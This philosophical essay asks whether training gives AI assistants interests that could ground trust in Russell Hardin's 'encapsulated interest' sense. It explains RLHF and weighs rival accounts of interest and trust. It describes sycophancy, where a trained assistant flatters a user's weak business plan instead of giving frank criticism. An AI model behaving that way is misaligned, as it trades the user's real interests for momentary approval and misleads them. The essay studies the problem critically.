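# Whether Training Gives AI Systems Interests That Can Encapsulate a User's

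## What is trust as encapsulated interest, and what is a trained objective?

The political theorist Russell Hardin developed the account of trust as encapsulated interest in books and articles around 2000. On this account, A trusts B when A thinks that B has an interest of B's own in taking A's interests seriously. Hardin was writing about people, such as friends, spouses, neighbours and colleagues. Many people now also take advice from AI assistants, programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Companies shape these programs by training, which means adjusting a program in a very large number of small steps so that some chosen quantity rises or falls. Both the philosophy of trust and the study of machine learning bear on whether training can give such a program an interest that could support trust in Hardin's sense.

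Suppose a user with a steady job wants to quit and start a business. The user's plan is weak because savings would cover only four months of living costs, nobody has paid for the product yet, and the sales forecast assumes a profit from the second month. After weeks of work on the plan, the user doesn't see these problems and asks an AI assistant whether it is good. The assistant might praise the user's courage and vision, or it might point out the limited savings and lack of customers and suggest testing the product before resigning. The criticism is more useful than the praise but less pleasant to read, and the user may need a year to find out how much more useful it was.

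Someone who showed the same plan to a friend with business experience would be trusting the friend to be frank. Trust is more than reliance, which is only counting on something to behave in a certain way, whatever its motives, if it has any. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, illustrates the difference with cars and alarm clocks. People say that they trust a car to start, but a car is at most reliable, so they are only relying on it. The user relies on the assistant, and Hardin's account gives a fairly exact test of whether the user could also be right to trust it.

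### Hardin's definition

The fullest statement of trust as encapsulated interest is Hardin's 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which treats trust and the trustworthiness of the other party as separate subjects. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces the definition from the book's first page. Hardin writes that when I trust you, I believe it is in your interest to take my interests seriously "in the relevant matter". He explains that you want our relationship to continue, so you have interests of your own in taking mine into account. In his words, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

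The word "therefore" is important because it gives B's reason for attending to A's interests, which is that they are A's and A matters to B in some way. If B attended to them for an unrelated reason, A might benefit just as much, but B's interests would not encapsulate A's.

Trust in this sense always has three parts: a truster A, a trustee B, and the matter X in which A trusts B. In her introduction to *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Karen Cook gives the example of a person who might trust a neighbour to handle the mail, manage some money during a holiday and feed the cat, but not to take the car or look after a child. She reports Hardin's view that simply saying A trusts B makes little sense unless the speaker has some list of this kind in mind. So the user may have good grounds to trust an assistant to correct the spelling of the business plan, but no grounds, or different ones, to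 trust it for a frank opinion of the plan.

Trust is also a belief on this account, so it can be mistaken. Karen Jones, who defends a rival view, notes in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that for Hardin, trusting someone just is believing that they are trustworthy. She explains that the good effects of trusting therefore cannot justify it. Someone who trusts without evidence, in the hope of some benefit, makes the mistake that people find in Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God for the sake of a reward. Jones herself leaves open whether people can be justified in knowingly trusting someone doubtful in the hope of encouraging them to become trustworthy. On Hardin's stricter view, whether a user is right to trust an AI assistant depends on whether the assistant, or whoever stands behind it, is trustworthy. Neither the user's warm feelings nor the usefulness of the advice can substitute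 for that.

Hardin (2004) restated the view in *Internet Capital*, an article on the social life of the internet, which traces the need for trust to the division of labour. People depend on doctors, lawyers and officials for knowledge they lack, and often cannot judge whether the work is any good. To trust B to do X, A then has to know both that B is competent to do X and that B has the will to do it. Encapsulated interest concerns the will, which an assistant might lack even if it had read every textbook on small business.

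For Hardin, saying that B encapsulates A's interests means that B has a strong interest in fulfilling A's trust. B might still betray A, and A need not believe otherwise. A might also trust B for other reasons, such as believing that B has a moral commitment to keeping agreements or wants to be the kind of person others can depend on. Hardin thinks these grounds are much rarer than encapsulated interest. If trustworthiness were a matter of character, one of us would have to be mistaken when you trust someone I distrust, but we can both be right if it depends on the relationship.

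### Why B would take A's interests in

In the standard case, given in the definition, B wants the relationship with A to continue. Cook adds a case in which B identifies with A so closely that B highly values A's welfare for its own sake, as a mother does her child's. B may also deal fairly with A because others will hear of it and B cares what they think.

Hardin takes the unusual view that reputation is a claim about what the other party stands to gain in future more than a record of past conduct. His example is John Wanamaker, who ran a department store in Philadelphia when nearly all sellers left buyers to bear the risk of a bad purchase. Wanamaker advertised a full refund on anything he had sold, no questions asked, so he had a great deal to lose if he broke his word. The promise was credible because the store needed repeat customers.

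Hardin declines to describe his own shopping as trust. With stores, he writes, "Competence is the whole story." He needs them to understand that their reputation matters to them and to act accordingly. There is some tension here, since a store that cares about repeat business does have an interest in treating its customers well. He seems to decide by how thick the relationship is. Trust in his sense exists between pairs of people and in networks where people do things for each other over years, with something significant at stake, and nobody can have vast numbers of such relationships. An AI assistant is a product that a company offers to the public, so his remark about stores is directly relevant to it.

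### Coincidence and enforcement

Two other arrangements can make B's conduct suit A. In neither does B encapsulate A's interests.

Interests that merely coincide are not enough for trust as encapsulated interest. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could rely on him as they could on a clock. Faulkner takes the example from Hardin, who says that the neighbours could trust Kant to do this only if he had "their interests at heart in deciding to take his walk". He did not, and they did not think he did. Kant walked for his own reasons, and if his neighbours had all come to need a signal at nine instead of eight, he would still have passed the window at eight. Perfect regularity is not enough for trust either. InterPARES Trust lists a remark, quoted by the writer Marek Kohn, in which Hardin says he has great confidence that the sun will rise each day but does not,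 in any meaningful sense, trust it to.

An assistant could be useful in this way. A program that answered every business plan with the same ten warnings, including one about savings and one about paying customers, would give our user good advice. It would give the same advice to a user with ample savings and a full order book, who might miss a good opportunity because of it. The program's output happens to fit the interests of people with weak plans, but it doesn't depend on the interests of the person asking.

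In the other arrangement, someone compels B. If B acts at gunpoint, Hardin says, it is pointless to speak of trust, because there is hardly any risk that B will default. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2004) writes in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that trust is irrelevant here because the person with the gun is certain of the victim's interests. A marriage that only the law holds together is a milder example. Where neither spouse can leave, each can be confident that the other will stay without any view of whether the other wants to. That confidence is not trust, and it would disappear if the law changed.

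| | What lies behind B's conduct | If A's interests changed | What A can reasonably have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Purposes of B's own that happen to suit A | B carries on as before | Reliance |
| Enforcement | A threat or a legal penalty | B does whatever avoids the penalty | Confidence |
| Encapsulation | B's stake in A, or in the relationship with A | B has a reason to change course too | Trust |

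The line between enforcement and encapsulation is less sharp than a table suggests, because losing a friend's company or a good reputation is also a kind of penalty. Farrell reports the philosopher Lawrence Becker's objection that Hardin's "cognitive" trust is ultimately just knowledge and power. Farrell replies that this oversimplifies, since people often have power over others, or know their interests well, without any trust arising. This reply shows that the concepts differ, but not how much pressure a relationship can bear before A's trust becomes mere confidence. Hardin's own criterion, that some real risk of default must remain, makes this a matter of degree.

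### The arithmetic of a continuing relationship

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of how a continuing relationship can give B a reason to treat A well. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, a player scores more by betraying whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other betrays.

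Now let the players meet again and again, and let a point in the next round be worth only a fraction *w* of a point in this one. The weight *w* covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose that A cooperates until B betrays, and after one betrayal never cooperates again. If B always cooperates, B's total is

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

If B betrays now, B gets 5 once and after that can do no better than 1 in each round, for a total of

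5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperation does at least as well when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With *w* at 0.9, B gets 30 points from steady cooperation and 14 from betrayal. With *w* at 0.3, B gets about 4.3 from cooperation and 5.4 from betrayal, so B does better to betray. At the higher weight, B has a self-interested reason to make sure A does not do badly.

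The calculation also shows when such a reason fails. It can fail when the temptation to betray is large. Hardin asks to whom you would sell your house on a legally unenforceable promise of large monthly payments for the next twenty years. If the payoff for betrayal rises from 5 to 21 and the other payoffs stay the same, the weight that B must put on the future rises from 0.5 to 18/20, or 0.9. The reason also fails if both players know which round is the last, because B then has no reason to cooperate in that round. A foresees this, so the round before becomes in effect the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Faulkner makes this point, and also the simpler one that if two people deal only once, B has no future dealings to protect.

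In the trust game, only one side is exposed, as when someone asks for advice. An investor has £100 and may hand it to a trustee. The money quadruples on the way, and the trustee can keep the £400 or send part of it back. If the trustee splits it, each ends with £200. Suppose the two play every week, and the investor never invests again after a week without a return. The trustee then compares 200/(1 − *w*) from always splitting with a single 400, where *w* is the weight of each week's payoff relative to the previous week's. Splitting is worth more when *w* is above 0.5. Yet when experimenters run the game only once, between people who know nothing of each other, investors and trustees mostly still cooperate. Self-interest in a future relationship cannot explain that. Faulkner holds that a theory of trust has to account for this everyday readiness to trust. It is evidence against encapsulated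 interest as an explanation of trust in general, but weaker evidence against the claim that a continuing relationship is one good ground for trust.

The calculation also assumes that A notices every betrayal, a limit that matters more for advice than for trade. Suppose A notices only a share *q* of betrayals and keeps cooperating after the rest. A single betrayal then gains B 2 points at once, but with probability *q* A notices it and B loses 2 points in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good for B only if *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). This threshold is 0.5, as before, when A notices everything, and 0.8 when A notices one betrayal in four. It approaches 1 as *q* approaches zero.

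The user with the business plan is in this position. Bad advice on the plan may take a year to show, and by then the user may blame the market. An adviser who valued only the user's continued company would have good reason to be frank about faults the user will soon discover and trace back to the adviser, but very little reason to be frank about the others. A friend who cared about the user's welfare would be frank about both. So it matters in practice why B encapsulates A's interests, even though Hardin's definition allows either reason.

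Faulkner objects that a judgement about what is in B's interest leaves out the evaluative part of trustworthiness, which is that keeping faith with A is the appropriate thing for B to do. A later book that Hardin wrote with Cook and Margaret Levi defines trust as the belief that the other has an incentive to act in one's interest or to take one's interests to heart. Woodruff (2008), in *Book review*, asked whether incentives can "truly whisper to the heart". Jones proposes to replace the incentive. For her, a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting on them. To count on someone is to build into one's plans an expectation that will leave one worse off if it proves false.

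The choice between these views affects what one would look for in a machine. On Jones's account, one would look for whether the assistant's answer changes because this user is about to resign based on it. Unlike Jones's account, Hardin's also requires B to have a stake of its own. People meet that requirement so easily that hardly anyone discusses it, but it is the first thing in doubt with an AI assistant.

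### What "interest" means here

In Hardin's formula, B's interest is whatever B has at stake in how things go with A. It need not be financial, or selfish in the everyday sense. Cook expects some readers to object to the term, but defends it because the definition covers relations between mothers and children and between intimates. The definition excludes pure altruism, where B helps A only because it is the right thing to do, though she thinks many apparent cases of altruism are, on closer analysis, nearer to encapsulated interest. Philosophers' accounts of interest disagree about whether something that a person built can have anything at stake.

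The interest that B is supposed to take in is close to A's well-being, and Cook moves freely between A's interests, A's "best interest" and A's welfare. This is natural. A salary, for example, is in a person's interest because of the life it pays for, and would stop being so if it paid for nothing or damaged their health. A person's interests can therefore differ from what they ask for or enjoy hearing. The user with the business plan asks for an opinion and hopes for a yes, but has a year's income, some savings and a career at stake. A friend who encapsulated the user's interests would attend to those stakes rather than to the user's approval, meaning any favourable signal the user gives at the moment, such as thanks or a click on a thumbs-up button.

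None of this entitles an adviser to decide for the user. Some people would rather try and fail than stay in a safe job, and for them a risky plan may be reasonable. The user has asked for an assessment, so their interest "in the relevant matter" is in having a sound assessment to decide by.

### How a company makes an assistant

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of changing them.

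Training begins with pretraining. The company runs an enormous body of text through the model, much of it from the internet and books. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words, and the process adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. A training objective is the quantity that training is set up to increase or decrease, and at this stage it is the size of the prediction error. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet much of an adviser. Given the business plan, it might continue with another page of the plan, an investor's scathing reply, or a friend's congratulations, since its training text contained all of these kinds of writing.

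Next the company usually trains the model on sample conversations, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. The company then has the model produce two answers to the same request, and a person, often a paid rater, marks the better one. A rater might take a few minutes to choose between the admiring and critical answers about the business plan. Because these choices are slow and costly to gather, the company uses them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people preferred mostly get higher numbers than the alternatives. It can then stand in for the raters and score millions of answers that no person has read.

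The last of the standard steps is reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The score is the reward, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. The reward is a number used to calculate how to change the parameters, not something the model receives and can keep or spend. The sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

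Providers, the companies that train these models or offer them to the public, vary the training process. Some replace many of the human raters with another model that compares answers against written principles. Many add tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems with tests, and some use thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the assistant, so a user's anger over bad advice doesn't change them unless the provider records it and trains the model again.

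Training produces a model with learned dispositions, which are stable tendencies to answer in one way rather than another. Which dispositions it learns depends a good deal on what the raters could judge. Hardin remarks that university students often cannot assess their teachers' competence but can assess how moved or entertained they were. A rater comparing two replies to a business plan is in a similar position. The tone of a reply is easy to judge, but the soundness of its advice depends on facts about markets and savings that the rater may not know. The rater also has less at stake than the user who is about to resign. If raters favour the admiring answer, even slightly and only on some kinds of request, the reward model will tend to pick up that preference and reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen it. A preference for frankness would be reinforced in the same way. Researchers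 use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, and many experiments have tested for it.

### The two questions

Someone might regard the reward function, the training objective, or the dispositions that training leaves in the model as interests. The provider also has commercial interests, and these may explain what an observer attributes to the model. One question is whether any of the first three is an interest in Hardin's sense, something the assistant has at stake that could give it its own reason to take the user's interests into account.

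The other question is what training leads an assistant to encapsulate. Raters and users supply approval, which is at best evidence of what is good for them. An assistant trained to closely match approval may encapsulate what users say they want, or what pleases them at the moment, instead of their real interests.

The answers can vary independently. An assistant with nothing at stake might still give the user excellent advice about the business plan, and the user could then rely on it much as Kant's neighbours relied on his walk. An assistant might also have a real interest in the user, or something close to one, but one directed at the wrong thing, such as the user's pleasure at the answer rather than how the user is living a year later.

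## Can something built to serve a user have interests in Hardin's sense?

On page 12 of *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin writes, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". This includes an automaton programmed to find out his interests and try to serve them, though he allows that he might come to rely on it heavily. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes the remark while arguing that patients can rely on diagnostic software but cannot trust it.

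Hardin's automaton serves its user much better than the program that answers every business plan with the same ten warnings, because it finds out what that person's interests are. It would warn a user with four months of savings, and it might encourage one with two years of savings and a full order book. If the user's interests changed, its conduct would change too, as a good friend's would. Hardin still does not count this as trust. The reason must therefore lie in what produces the automaton's conduct, so a company could not fix the problem just by making an assistant more helpful.

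A page earlier, Hardin says that trust takes more than expecting someone to act in a certain way. I must also believe that you have the relevant motivations and "that you deliberately take my interests into account because they are mine". An automaton might fall short because it is not free to act otherwise, because it does not care whose interests it serves, or because it has no motives of its own. A trained model fares differently on each of these points.

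### Programmed and trained

"Fully programmed" suggests a machine whose every response a programmer has set in advance, like a vending machine. It might break down, but it can't choose to let its owner down. As in the gunman case that Farrell reports, certainty leaves no room for trust. On this reading, the automaton isn't a candidate for trust because it lacks discretion, meaning some latitude to decide how to look after what the truster has left with it.

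Nobody programs a language model in that sense. Engineers set up the training, but they do not write a rule for what to say about four months of savings, and they would not find one in the parameters. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, discusses Andreas Matthias's argument that it would be unfair to hold designers responsible for what learning machines do, since nobody controls the machines closely enough. Ryan rejects this conclusion because a carmaker should not be able to avoid responsibility when its software causes a crash. But his objection does not require that such machines act only as their designers planned.

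Acting in unplanned ways is not enough for discretion, since a die is unpredictable and has none. But a user who hands over a twenty-page business plan and asks only whether it is good leaves the adviser to decide which pages to examine, how much weight to give the savings and how to put the bad news. An assistant settles all of these matters in its answer, and settles them differently for different plans. The user runs a real risk that it will settle them badly. Even Ryan, who denies that people can trust AI, accepts that they are vulnerable to it.

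A more philosophical doubt concerns freedom. Ryan retells an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but he thinks accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because with that software it could not freely have done anything else.

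If this were a sufficient reason, it would threaten trust between people as well, since what a friend says about the business plan may also follow from the state of the friend's brain and the situation. Compatibilist philosophers hold that people can still act freely, so long as their acts come from their own reasons and wishes. If they are right, the trouble with Johnny-Bot is that its refusal did not come from any reason of its own. A lack of discretion is then no separate ground for excluding a trained model, and whether to exclude it depends on motive.

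Similarly, something built to serve may still serve for reasons of its own. Medical schools train students to put patients first, breeders and trainers shape a guide dog from before its birth, and evolution explains much of why mothers look after their children. None of this shows that the motives don't belong to the doctor, the dog or the mother. But students and puppies already have welfare and wishes of their own when their training begins. It is much less clear that a model has either when a company begins to adjust its parameters.

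### "Because they are mine"

An automaton serves whoever owns it. If a neighbour sat down at the user's keyboard with a plan for a bakery, the assistant would work on it just as diligently and lose nothing. Its parameters are the same for every user. Some providers let an assistant keep notes between conversations, so it can bring up the user's savings a month later, but having notes about a user does not make the assistant attached to them.

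How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads "mine". On a strict reading, B must value A in particular, or the relationship with A, as a friend does. Neither the assistant nor a night nurse who looks after whichever patients are on the ward meets that condition. On a looser reading, B need only be moved by what A stands to lose. The nurse easily meets this condition, and an assistant whose answer depends on what this user would lose by resigning meets at least the observable part of it. Hardin's emphasis on valuing a relationship and his reluctance to say that he trusts stores both suggest the strict reading. He would probably count the nurse as trustworthy from moral commitment, a ground for trust that he accepts but thinks rare.

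Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, argues that the obstacle lies in how the machine understands itself. A story by the philosopher John Perry helps explain the idea. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag so he can tell them about it, until he realises that he is that shopper. He already knew that somebody was making a mess. He can express what he learns only with the word "I", and learning it makes him stop and deal with the bag.

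Buechner argues that nobody can program an artificial agent, ChatGPT included, with a self or even a simulation of one, so such an agent can never take Perry's last step. It can understand that someone trusts a certain agent, described without words like "I" and "me", but it cannot know that it is that agent. It therefore cannot know that anyone trusts it, or what it would be to have a responsibility itself.

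That would settle the matter on Jones's account, on which a trustworthy person responds to the fact that someone is counting on them. It is a weaker objection to Hardin's account, because having an interest seems to take less than knowing that one has it. A dog presumably has no idea of itself as the one its owner trusts, but it has plenty at stake in how the owner treats it. Buechner's claim is also hard to test on a language model. A model can use "I" competently, correcting its own earlier advice and telling its own remarks from the user's, and it is not obvious what further evidence would show understanding.

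Another of Buechner's arguments does not depend on a theory of the self. Suppose Jack has done a task every time Jill asked. Buechner says she should not trust him on that record alone, since he may have done it only because he felt like it and may feel differently tomorrow. Similarly, a user who has had a year of frank advice from an assistant knows its record but not what produced it. The provider could also replace the model overnight with a differently trained one.

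### Four accounts of having an interest

The most serious reason for excluding the automaton is that it has no interests of its own, and so none that could include its owner's. Hatherley takes this view of AI in general. He says AI systems cannot encapsulate a patient's interests or bear a patient goodwill because "they lack motivation entirely". He has in mind programs that detect eye disease in photographs or predict which patients will return to hospital, and for these his claim is hard to dispute. But he gives little argument for it, and such programs are an easier case than one that can discuss somebody's career for an hour. Whether the claim also applies to that kind of program depends on what it takes to have an interest, and philosophers have given at least four answers.

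Perhaps the most natural account is that a thing has interests only if it has **a good of its own**, so that matters can go well or badly for it. Joel Feinberg set out the classic version in a 1974 essay, *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. A car needs petrol and oil to run, he observed, but running out is no tragedy for the car. He thought that mere things lack interests because they have no wishes, drives or aims from which interests could arise. In *Harm to Others* (1984) he added that someone has an interest in a thing when they stand to gain or lose by what becomes of it. For a language model, the question is whether anything could be bad for the model itself. Deletion or a year of abusive conversations might be. But people who worry about these usually do so because the model might feel something, and nobody has shown that any model does.

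Others hold that having **desires or preferences** is enough for having interests, since the world can satisfy or frustrate them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini apply this view to machines in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main example is a language agent, a program that calls on a language model, records its observations, goals and plans in writing, and consults the record before acting. Researchers at Stanford and Google built such agents as characters in a small simulated town, where the characters planned their days, recalled earlier conversations and passed on invitations to a party.

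Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents plausibly have beliefs and desires on leading accounts of both. If well-being consists in getting what one desires, their lives can go well or badly even if they feel nothing. Both steps are disputable. The recorded goals may be only text that steers the program, not desires, and satisfying a desire may not contribute to well-being if nobody feels or cares about the result. An assistant that answers one question and keeps no record is a weaker candidate for having interests than the characters in the town, though providers increasingly give assistants notes and long tasks.

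Daniel Dennett requires even less, only that a thing have **aims that an observer does well to ascribe**. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a thing's behavior by assuming it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to do whatever would get it what it wants. People who play against a chess computer expect it to move a threatened queen, though hardly any of them could follow its circuits. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He puts the thermostat at the bottom of a continuous scale that runs up to people, though a description of its switch predicts its behavior just as well. The method is more useful with a language model, because an observer who assumes the model is trying to answer a question about savings can predict far more than anyone could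 from its billions of parameters.

The arithmetic of continuing relationships requires only aims in this sense. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited other researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, for the same points that A and B played for. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. One could describe it as protecting a valuable relationship, though it was a program a few lines long and the points meant nothing to it. The theory of repeated games cannot by itself distinguish a player with something at stake from one that merely acts as though it had.

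The last answer is based on **function**, or what a thing is for. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, use function to explain trust, although they do not claim that functions are interests. They object that most theories of trustworthiness require a human kind of psychology, such as goodwill or good character, while a self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy whether or not it has a will. For them, trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function.

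A function can come from the designer's intention. It can also come from a history in which things of that kind continued to exist partly because they brought some benefit, as hearts did by pumping blood. Simion and Kelp call the second kind an etiological function and give it precedence when the two conflict. They imagine a cancer-detecting program whose faulty design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The program does everything its design requires but is still not trustworthy, because programs of its kind exist to find tumours. On this account, an assistant can be more or less trustworthy as an adviser without having any inner life.

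It is harder to say what the assistant would owe the user. An assistant that flatters a weak business plan is malfunctioning if assistants have spread because their advice did people good. But if they have spread because people enjoy using them, the flattery starts to look like proper functioning, unless we deny that enjoyment is the kind of benefit that counts.

In *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013), John Basl and Ronald Sandler connect function more closely to interest. Some environmental philosophers say that a tree has a good of its own, based on what natural selection has shaped its parts to do. Basl and Sandler reply that selection shapes artefacts too, since makers copy the designs that work and drop the rest. Anyone who grants the tree a good on these grounds must therefore grant one to a tin opener. Some readers will accept this conclusion, and others will see it as a reason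 to reconsider whether trees have a good of their own.

The four accounts sort familiar cases quite differently:

| | A good of its own | Desires or preferences | Aims worth ascribing | A function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Barely | Yes, from its design |
| Company | Disputed: perhaps only its people's | Only through its people's decisions | Yes | Yes, from its founders and its history |
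| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from evolution and breeding |
| Language model | Doubtful | Disputed, with a better case for agents that keep goals | Yes | Yes, from its provider and perhaps its history |

An interest in Hardin's sense cannot be a function, because then a thermostat would encapsulate the householder's interest in a warm house. In his definition, the trusted party's interest is also its reason for attending to the person who trusts it. A thermostat's function may explain why it exists and how it ought to behave, but the thermostat does not keep the house warm in order to fulfil that function.

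Aims in Dennett's sense come closer to Hardin's interests because they explain conduct, but having one doesn't mean that the agent gains or loses anything. The chess computer moves its queen because it is trying to win, in that sense, but unless there is more to say about it, losing isn't bad for it. Hardin needs an interest that both motivates B and matters to B. A desire fits best, since it motivates by its nature and, on many theories of well-being, its satisfaction matters to B. Hardin's wording supports this. In a 2006 passage quoted in *The Conditions of Trust* (Pope, 2024), he says that "the desire for the relationship to continue" unifies encapsulated interests. So the argument about language models is mainly about whether they have desires, and whether a desire without feeling can make its owner better or worse off.

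### Do interests need feelings?

Ryan's answer to the last part is no. He allows that programmers may give an AI system motivational states, but says that it cannot feel satisfaction or suffering, and that it is difficult to say anything matters to an agent that consciously feels nothing. On this view, even if an intelligent, goal-directed model replied very considerately to a worried user, what happened to the user would not matter to it.

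Companies are a problem for this view, because people commonly speak of a company's interests without thinking that the company feels anything. A fine is bad for a company and a loyal customer is good for it. A company can also pursue the same goals for a century while every employee and shareholder is replaced. Hardin himself speaks of stores and their reputation in terms of interests. In the 2006 passage, he says people may want a relationship to continue "for whatever reason, from merely financial interests, to deeper emotional ties", and companies have many financial interests.

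Someone who sides with Ryan can answer that talk of a company's interests is shorthand for the interests of people. Suppose the owners of a family brewery all want to close it, pay the staff generously and retire. The staff are content, the creditors have been paid, and the customers like other beers just as well. If the brewery closes, it is hard to say that anything bad has happened to it.

Directors owe duties to the company itself and may not help a majority of shareholders drain its funds. That rule exists largely to protect people, namely minority shareholders and creditors, so it gives little reason to think that a company has interests of its own.

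Ryan describes a similar disagreement about trust in organisations. Some philosophers think we can trust an organisation as an entity because it has a commitment or goodwill towards us. Others think that trusting an organisation means trusting the people in it to keep to its standards. Ryan says his argument against trusting AI leaves room for trust in organisations. This is true only if he takes the second view, or if he finds in organisations some commitment that does not depend on feeling. If a company could have goodwill towards its customers as an entity, without feeling anything, then a lack of feeling could not be what prevents a machine from having goodwill too.

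Ryan takes the example of eBay from Jeff Buechner and Tavani, who argue that people trust the whole network of staff, sellers and software that makes an auction work. Ryan instead says that users rely on the website and the algorithm that recommends products, and trust the company or the individuals in it.

We ascribe interests to companies even though a company doesn't itself feel anything. But real companies are full of people who do, so they don't show that interests could exist where nobody feels anything. Testing that would require a company with no people in it. Suppose that software runs a firm's warehouses, answers its customers and reinvests its profits, and that the last shareholder has died without heirs. The firm still competes, avoids fines and keeps its regular customers happy. If we think it still has interests of its own, it will be hard to deny that a language agent with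 lasting goals has them too. If we think nothing is at stake for the firm any more, we are assuming that having a stake depends on feeling somewhere. A language model would then need feelings of its own to have interests, or its interests would be borrowed from people and belong to them.

Intuitions about the empty firm are not strong evidence either way, partly because nobody has lived with one. They do show that sentience and complexity are separate matters. Adding warehouses, customers and better software makes the firm better at pursuing goals, but it does not seem to change the mind of someone who thinks nothing is at stake for the firm, and a more capable language model will not change that person's mind either.

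Dogs create the opposite difficulty. A dog has interests on every account, because it can suffer, wants things and goes after them. Yet Ryan holds that an owner who comes home to a torn couch can reasonably feel disappointed in the dog but not betrayed, because the owner only relied on it. Having interests is therefore not enough for trust in Ryan's sense, since only a moral agent can betray someone. Hardin's definition does not explicitly require moral agency. A dog might still fall short of it by lacking the ability to consider its owner's interests deliberately, though some dogs may have a little of that ability.

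### Trust without an interest of the machine's own

Much of the philosophical debate about trusting AI concerns accounts of trust that demand less of the machine than Hardin's does. *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* describes the view these accounts oppose, that trust is reliability plus certain capacities of an agent, and that we can only rely on machines because they lack those capacities. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about which capacities are missing. One of Hatherley's arguments concerns responsibility. Trusting a doctor places an obligation on the doctor, who is to blame for failing to meet it. If a program misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, we look for someone to blame among its designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital.

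Ryan compares three accounts of trust. For A to trust B, all three require that A has confidence in B, thinks B competent and is vulnerable to what B does. Affective accounts add that B must act from goodwill towards A, and normative accounts add that B must be committed to doing what B ought to do. The rational account adds no further condition, because under it B's motives are irrelevant. Ryan argues that AI meets only the rational account's conditions, and he dismisses that account as describing reliance rather than trust. He illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. Under the rational account, the women could trust him despite his motives.

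Philosophers often count Hardin among the rational theorists of trust, but his account differs from the one Ryan describes because B's motive is central to it. Hardin would class the employer under enforcement. An AI system can therefore pass Ryan's rational test without coming any closer to encapsulated interest.

Pope replies to Ryan that prediction can be enough for real trust. Two thieves who plan a robbery together may have no goodwill toward each other and recognise no duty beyond the job, yet each can still trust the other to do their part. Pope distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an act. To trust something is to be disposed to rely on it. A carpenter who picks up her old hammer over an unfamiliar one trusts the old hammer. She might use the new one if she had to, but she would not yet trust it. Pope argues that insisting this is only reliance assumes the conclusion. He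 thinks people plainly can trust AI, and that the important question is whether they should.

In discussing Hardin, however, Pope concedes that AI does not have reasons or interests "in any straightforward sense", so our trust has no effect on how it performs. He defends trust in machines by appealing to other kinds of trust. Pope, Ryan and Hatherley therefore disagree little about encapsulated interest itself, and much more about whether anything short of it, or of goodwill, should be called trust.

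Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò take a similar route in a reply to Hatherley, *Trust does not need to be human* (2021). They propose that to trust a medical AI is to rely on it with little monitoring or control, so a doctor who checks every output relies on the program without trusting it. This definition would fit a user who has stopped rereading the assistant's advice before acting on it, but it describes only the truster. People also stop checking when they are tired or when the advice is flattering, and the definition does not require the assistant to have any stake in how things turn out for them.

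Pope discusses in detail Pepijn Al's 2022 argument against trusting AI, which emphasises responsiveness. People's trust gives a trustee a reason to come through for them, and Al thinks that AI systems cannot respond to it. Institutions can, through their rules and procedures for holding people to account. Al accepts that a guide dog's owner is wrong to trust it if it reacts to the owner's needs only because trainers have drilled it in certain tasks. If the dog recognises those needs and responds to them, the owner can trust it.

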